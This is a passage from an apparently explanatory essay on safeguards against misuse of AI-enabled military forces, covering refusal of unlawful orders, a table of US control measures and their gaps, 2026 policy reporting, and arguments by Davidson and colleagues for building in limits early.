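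The case for machines that refuse illegal orders is less convincing when the law itself is in dispute. Suppose a president and a state governor both claim command of the same National Guard drones, and no court has ruled. The drones must obey one of them or do nothing, and their designers will have made that choice in advance. Human approvers from more than one institution would be better able to handle such a case. Machines should probably refuse only in clear cases, such as an order to stop a legislature from meeting.

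### What armed forces have adopted

Outside nuclear forces, the measures militaries have adopted mostly cover how they buy and approve weapons and do little to divide the power to give orders.

| Measure | Closest known practice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and the two-person rule | US nuclear forces use both | They do not restrain the president |
| Approval by several officials | US policy requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | It covers new weapons, not individual orders, and the officials all serve under the secretary |
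| Off-switches | US policy requires clear procedures for switching autonomous weapons off | It does not divide control of the switch |
| Several suppliers | US law requires open interfaces in major weapons programs | Many units still share one platform, such as Maven |
| Limit on how much force one person directs | None known for autonomous weapons | |
| Government definitions with logged changes | The 2026 defense act created a structure for setting standards | It does not yet reach the main command platforms |
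| Outside audits | The Pentagon's own testing office evaluates major systems | The office belongs to the department it checks |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | None known in a fielded weapon, though many states have endorsed a declaration that military AI use must follow the law of war | The declaration binds no machine |

China divides authority over human units between commanders and political commissars. Like the locks on American nuclear weapons, this arrangement protects the top leader from subordinates but does not limit the leader.

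Current US policy mostly favors speed. A January 2026 memo from Hegseth calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reported that the Senate committee's proposed drone command would have special authority over testing. The headquarters responsible for the machines would then help judge whether they were safe. The House committee's bill would add a check by requiring the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

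Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before trying to seize power. They expect that one person would find it harder to undo government oversight and limits that suppliers build into their technology. They also argue that leaders should accept such limits now, while none of them knows who might later be able to abuse AI-enabled forces.
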